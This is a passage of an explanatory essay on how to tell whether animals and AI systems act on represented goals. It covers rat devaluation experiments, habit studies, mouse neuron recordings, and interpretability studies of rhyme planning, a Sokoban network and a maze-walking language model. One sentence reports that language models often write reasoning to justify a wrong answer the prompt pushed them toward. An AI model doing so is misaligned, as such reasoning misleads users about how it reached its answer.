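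Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff disputed Heyes and Dickinson's criteria. One defence of the chicks is that approaching food works almost everywhere, so it is reasonable to keep trying. Heyes and Dickinson answered that when approaching food cancels it, an animal that has stopped approaching starts again after it earns food by staying away. A belief that approaching brings food can't explain this, because the animal got the food by staying away.

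They also warned that a mental map can affect what an animal does without working as a belief. Finding a map in a brain or neural network therefore doesn't by itself show that the agent acts on a belief about how to get what it wants.

### Making a rat's reward unattractive

Christopher Adams and Dickinson (1981) tested the desire half of this account with outcome devaluation. The experiment had four stages:

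1. Hungry rats pressed a lever to earn one kind of food, such as sugar pellets. They also received another kind of pellet for free, whatever they did.
2. The researchers gave the rats one of the foods and then injected them with lithium chloride, which made them ill, until they refused to eat it. For half the rats this was the food they had earned, and for the rest it was the free food.
3. The rats could press the lever again, but no food came. Those that had learned to dislike the earned food pressed less.
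4. The researchers let the lever deliver food again, to check that the rats no longer worked for the food that had made them ill.

The third stage matters because no food came, so the rats couldn't learn during the test that pressing now produced something unpleasant. They had to combine two things they had learned separately: that pressing brought sugar, and that sugar was now unpleasant. A link between seeing the lever and pressing it contains nothing about sugar, so the illness could not have selectively weakened it. General sickness or fear of the box can't explain the result either, since both groups had been ill.

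In 1996, Dickinson and colleagues addressed the possibility that the rats had merely stopped liking the lever because it reminded them of sugar. They trained rats to push a pole one way for one food and the other way for another. After the researchers devalued one food, the rats pushed less in the direction that had produced it. Both foods came from pushing the same pole, so its attractiveness can't explain why the rats preferred one direction.

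Lever pressing in Adams and Dickinson's experiment therefore meets all three conditions. The rats had a state that was specific to sugar, had formed before the test, and affected pressing when the sugar's value changed. The researchers inferred this state from behaviour rather than observing it in the brain, but the result is hard to explain without it.

The state can also be out of date. Bernard Balleine and Dickinson found in 1991 that after a single illness, rats kept pressing for the food unless they had tasted it again since. Those that hadn't were working for food they would have found disgusting. A rat can thus pursue an outcome because of a stored evaluation that is wrong, as one would expect if it represents the outcome.

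### When an action becomes a habit

Adams (1982) showed that the same movement can pass the test early in training and fail it later. Rats earned either 100 or 500 sugar pellets by pressing a lever, and Adams then made some rats in each group averse to sugar. In a test without food, the averse rats with 100 rewarded presses pressed less than rats that still liked sugar, while those with 500 pressed about as much as rats that still liked it. Both averse groups were equally unwilling to eat sugar, but after the longer training this aversion no longer affected their pressing.

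Psychologists call such behaviour a habit. Similarly, an experienced driver who brakes at a red light expects the car to slow, but that expectation doesn't make him brake. The rat acting from habit fails the influence condition, and may also fail the content condition if it doesn't think of sugar when it presses.

Long training doesn't always make rats insensitive to devaluation. Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla (1985) trained rats extensively on different actions for different foods, and the rats still performed an action less after its food was devalued. Having to keep track of which action earns which food may make a rat more likely to keep representing the foods.

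The effect has been hard to produce in people. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues (2009) had volunteers press buttons for snacks, then let them eat one snack until they were tired of it. People with one day of training pressed less for that snack, while people with three days pressed as much as before. Sanne de Wit and colleagues (2018) reported five failures to produce habits by longer training. Two experiments tried to repeat Tricomi's. Two others used tasks in which people acted to avoid something unpleasant, and the fifth tested whether people responded for rewards that had lost their value. In all five, people with more training were no less sensitive to the outcomes of their actions.

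In 2022, Eva Pool and colleagues published a larger attempt by four laboratories, which had registered their methods in advance and also found no overall effect of training. A further, unplanned analysis suggested that calmer participants formed habits with practice, whereas more stressed participants responded habitually from the start.

Other work suggests that people do form habits but can usually override them. Robert Hardwick and colleagues (2019) had people practise pressing a particular key for each of several symbols, then changed the correct keys for some of them. People who had practised a lot often pressed the old key when they had to answer within a few tenths of a second, but pressed the new one when they had slightly more time. The experiment changed the correct action rather than the value of a reward, so it doesn't directly test devaluation. But it could explain de Wit's failures,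 since her participants could mostly take the time they needed.

Hardwick's experiment also complicates the timing condition. Participants knew the new rule before each symbol appeared, but this knowledge took longer than the habit to affect their finger movements. A tennis player returning a fast serve may similarly represent an aim that takes too long to influence some of her movements.

### Neurons that track progress

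Devaluation experiments show that a rat's lever pressing depends on some state that stands for food, but they don't show what that state is like. Recordings from neurons can help with this. In *A cellular basis for mapping behavioural structure* (El-Gaby, Harris and colleagues, 2024), 13 mice learned to find drops of water in a maze of nine platforms. Four platforms gave water, but only in a fixed order, and after the fourth the loop started again. The researchers then moved the rewards to make a new loop, up to 40 times.

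Experienced mice knew that the platforms formed a loop, not just where each one was. The first time they reached the fourth platform in a new loop, they went straight back to the first more often than chance would predict, although they had never made that trip for water before.

El-Gaby and colleagues recorded neurons in the medial frontal cortex of seven mice. They found that 74 per cent of the neurons tracked how far the mouse had come towards its next reward. One neuron might fire just after the mouse set out and another just before it arrived, whether the trip was long or short and wherever it ended.

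The neurons that respond only to progress don't seem to represent the mouse's goal, since a cell that fires near the end of every trip can't help the mouse choose between two platforms. The researchers also found no cells that always represented the second or third stage of the loop. When the rewards moved, only 24 per cent of the cells that preferred one stage kept that preference, about the 25 per cent expected by chance.

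But some progress neurons were also tied to particular places. Suppose water is available on platforms 1, 9, 5 and 7, in a repeating loop, and a neuron fires three rewards after each visit to platform 9. It will fire when the mouse reaches platform 1, the last stop before 9. If the next loop runs 9, 3, 8, 2, the same neuron will fire at platform 2, which is now the last stop before 9.

Such a neuron might only record that the mouse was at platform 9 three rewards ago. In a repeating loop, remembering the past and anticipating the future are nearly the same. To separate them, El-Gaby and colleagues statistically controlled for the mouse's previous ten rounds of choices. The neurons' activity still predicted whether the mouse would return to the place in question, sometimes tens of seconds later (p = 0.007). It did so only at the moment in the loop when each neuron normally fired.

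So the claim that the goal isn't represented is too strong if the goal is a place. *Predictive goal coding by dentate gyrus somatostatin-expressing interneurons in male mice* (Yuan, Cazala and colleagues, 2025) also reports cells in another brain region, the hippocampus, that became active before trained mice reached a rewarded location. Monkeys can use a picture to identify which goal to pursue before they select a movement, and *Cortico-basal ganglia networks subserving goal-directed behavior mediated by conditional visuo-goal association* describes neurons that represent the abstract goal at that stage.

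The claim is harder to refute if the goal is the water. Every reward in El-Gaby's maze was the same, so researchers can't distinguish a neuron that stood for "platform 9 next" from one that stood for "water at platform 9 next". Some neurons were tied to places on the route that gave no water, which suggests they represented steps in the journey whether or not the mouse wanted anything there. Researchers could test whether the neurons also represent the reward by giving two different drinks and devaluing one.

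The neurons in El-Gaby's study also haven't been shown to meet the influence condition, because the study only recorded them. The researchers propose activating selected cells with light, and predict that this would send a mouse to a chosen platform tens of seconds after the light goes off.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

Inner states are easier to alter in artificial neural networks, because researchers can change any number inside a network and run it again. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic did this in 2025 with the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, so it could write a rhyming line by choosing the rhyme only when it reaches the end.

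The model received a first line ending in "grab it" and wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". To see how, the researchers built a more readable approximation of the model from units called features, many of which respond to something recognisable, such as a certain word or sound. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

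When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model ended the line with "habit". When they suppressed the feature for the rhyme instead, the line ended with "jaguar", as Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* reports. They also added the feature for an unrelated word, "rabbit" or "green", at the line break of 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with that word 70 per cent of the time. In the original couplet, altering the features anywhere except the line break had no such effect.

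The "rabbit" feature also affected the earlier words in the line, which is evidence against the objection that "rabbit" was just the model's likely next word, active a few words early. Suppressing the feature changed the earlier part of the line to suit "habit", and adding "green" produced a differently built sentence that led up to "green". In one poem, adding "rabbit" produced a line about a hare, so the feature seems to carry some of the word's meaning as well as its spelling.

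The rhyme therefore meets all three conditions in this example. The goal covers only one word at the end of one line, and the broader aim of writing a couplet came from the prompt. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method may have missed some, or the model may not always plan.

*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* bases its definition of planning on the objection about the intervening words. A model plans only if one representation helps cause both the planned word and the earlier words that lead up to it. For example, a model that is going to write "accountant" must first write "an" rather than "a". Some models meet this definition in such simple cases, since removing the feature for "accountant" changes their output. When writing couplets, models often settled on a rhyme early, but even large ones seldom planned far ahead.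 *What's the Plan?* (2026) applied simpler methods to many models and found that altering their internal activity could change both their rhymes and their answers to questions.

There is also indirect evidence that models settle on an answer before they reason towards it. *What's the Plan?* points out that models often write reasoning to justify a wrong answer when the prompt pushes them towards it. A model that does this must have been considering the answer before it wrote the reasons. People in choice-blindness experiments, by contrast, gave reasons for choosing a face they had never chosen.

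### Plans in a box-pushing network

A line of verse takes a few seconds to read, so a rhyme is a short-range goal. Sokoban requires longer plans. The player moves around walls on a grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a single push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned the box-pushing game Sokoban by trial and error over 250 million moves. The network had no built-in planning procedure or model of how boxes move. They trained small probes on its activations. For each square, one probe predicted whether the network's character would later step there, and from which direction. Another predicted whether the character would push a box off the square, and in which direction.

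These probes did far better than probes that saw only the board. When drawn as arrows, their predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Some paths grew forward from a box and others backward from a target. At times the network seemed to start on a direct route, then replace it with a longer one because the direct route was blocked. When the researchers made the network wait five moves before acting, the decoded plans became more accurate.

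Bush and colleagues then tried to change the plans. They designed 200 levels in which the character could take a short or a long route, and 200 in which a box could. The network normally took the short route. They altered its activations to represent that it would never use the squares on the short route, and added an arrow pointing along the long one. If the activations were only a by-product of the network's decisions, changing them should have made little difference.

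| | Altered plan | Random alteration of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| Character takes the long route | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| Box takes the long route | 56–81% | 4–32% |

The ranges cover the network's three layers. Some of the figures for random alterations are high, which shows how easily an intervention can disturb a network. Altering the plans worked much better. The probes also showed that the network had formed a new plan along the long route rather than merely straying from the short one.

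The plans meet all three conditions, since they represent pushes that haven't happened yet, come before them and help produce them. It is less clear that the network represents its overall goal. Its plans end at targets, but the targets are visible on the board throughout, and training by reward could have built "get boxes onto targets" into how it constructs routes. The General Problem Solver stored its main goal as a description that someone could replace, and nobody has yet found an equivalent description in this network.

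### A language model in a maze

Researchers can give a language model its overall goal in words. Raghu Arghal and colleagues did this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, where they had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigate mazes made of text. The prompt showed walls, open squares, the model's position and a square marked G, and included an instruction to reach G in as few steps as possible. The model chose one step at a time. The mazes ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open rooms to dense networks of corridors. The model attempted each of the 300 mazes ten times.

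The model took the best available step 97 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 79 per cent on the largest. Reflecting or rotating a maze, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference, as one would expect if the model was responding to the task and not to incidental details of the layout.

The model had more trouble with keys. When a locked door blocked the way, it always fetched the key and reached the goal. But when the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs. Three-quarters of the steps that took it off the best route were towards the key. In other mazes, which had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model collected the key in 67 per cent of runs.

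Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from games that keys bring progress, and that the prompt didn't fully suppress this association. The model's behaviour resembles that of the rats that kept pressing for sugar they no longer wanted. The comparison is loose, because nobody tested whether the model represented the key as something worth having. A few of the keys may also have been on the model's route.

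The researchers next trained probes to reconstruct the maze from the model's activations, and the results suggest that the model had an approximate map. The best probe identified about 70 to 76 per cent of squares correctly, depending on the size of the grid. It nearly always marked the true goal square as a goal, but often marked its neighbours too. The square it rated most likely to be the goal was on average less than two steps from the true one, even on the largest grids.

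The decoded map helped explain some of the model's mistakes. Of the steps that were wrong in the real maze, an average of 58 per cent would have been right in the decoded one. A model that goes the wrong way because it represents the goal in the wrong place is still heading for the goal it represents. However, the model's steps fitted the real maze slightly better overall than the decoded map, so the probe missed some of the information the model had about the maze.

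A separate decoder tried to predict the model's next ten moves all at once. After the model had reasoned about its move, the decoder got the next move right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Before the reasoning, it got all of the next five moves right 7 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing. Guessing is a weak comparison, though, because routes often repeat the same move several times, and a decoder can learn that pattern without detecting a plan in the model.

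The information was therefore in the model, but a probe can read information that the model doesn't use. To check, the researchers moved the goal or the starting point in a maze and copied the model's activations from one version into the other. Copying a single layer never changed the model's choice in 456 attempts. Copying every layer at once did change it, but only when done at the words that described the maze or just before the model gave its answer. Replacing everything the model has computed about the maze is much like showing it another maze, so this result confirms that the model responds to where G is, which was already clear from its behaviour, but doesn't identify a state that serves as its goal.

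GPT-OSS-20B thus hasn't met the influence condition, and it has only partly met the content condition. The prompt stated the goal and repeated it at every step, and G was always visible, so the model never had to keep an absent goal in mind, as the man in the kitchen does when he looks for matches. The researchers also tried hiding most of the maze, including the goal, until the model came close. GPT-OSS-20B then walked into walls and retraced its steps. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, avoided the walls but also retraced its steps and headed for dead ends it had already seen. Both usually reasoned only about the next step. The researchers attributed this behaviour to a lack of practice at such puzzles and left these puzzles out of the main study.

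GPT-OSS-20B is also small for a 2026 language model, and the researchers set it to reason only briefly. Its blurred map is therefore weak evidence of how the largest systems represent a goal they work towards for hours.

### Which behaviour passes

| Behaviour | Content | Timing | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rat presses after brief training | Yes, the particular food | Yes | Yes |
| Rat presses after long training | Doubtful | Doubtful | No |
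| Mouse runs its loop for water | Yes for places, unknown for water | Yes | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming line | Yes, the last word | Yes | Yes |
| Sokoban network moves boxes | Yes, the route | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-OSS-20B walks to a marked square | Partly | Yes | Not for any single layer tested |

The failures in the table have different meanings. Adams changed the value of sugar and the well-trained rats still pressed the lever, which is good evidence that the sugar wasn't motivating them. Nobody has altered the mouse's neurons, and an alteration that works on GPT-OSS-20B may need to change several layers together, so the mouse and the model could still pass.

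In every behaviour that passes these tests, the represented outcome is something close to the action, such as a pellet, a word or a route. To show that the Sokoban network also represents solving the puzzle, researchers would have to find an internal state they could alter to make the network plan a sensible way to leave one box off its target, carry out that plan, and then stop.
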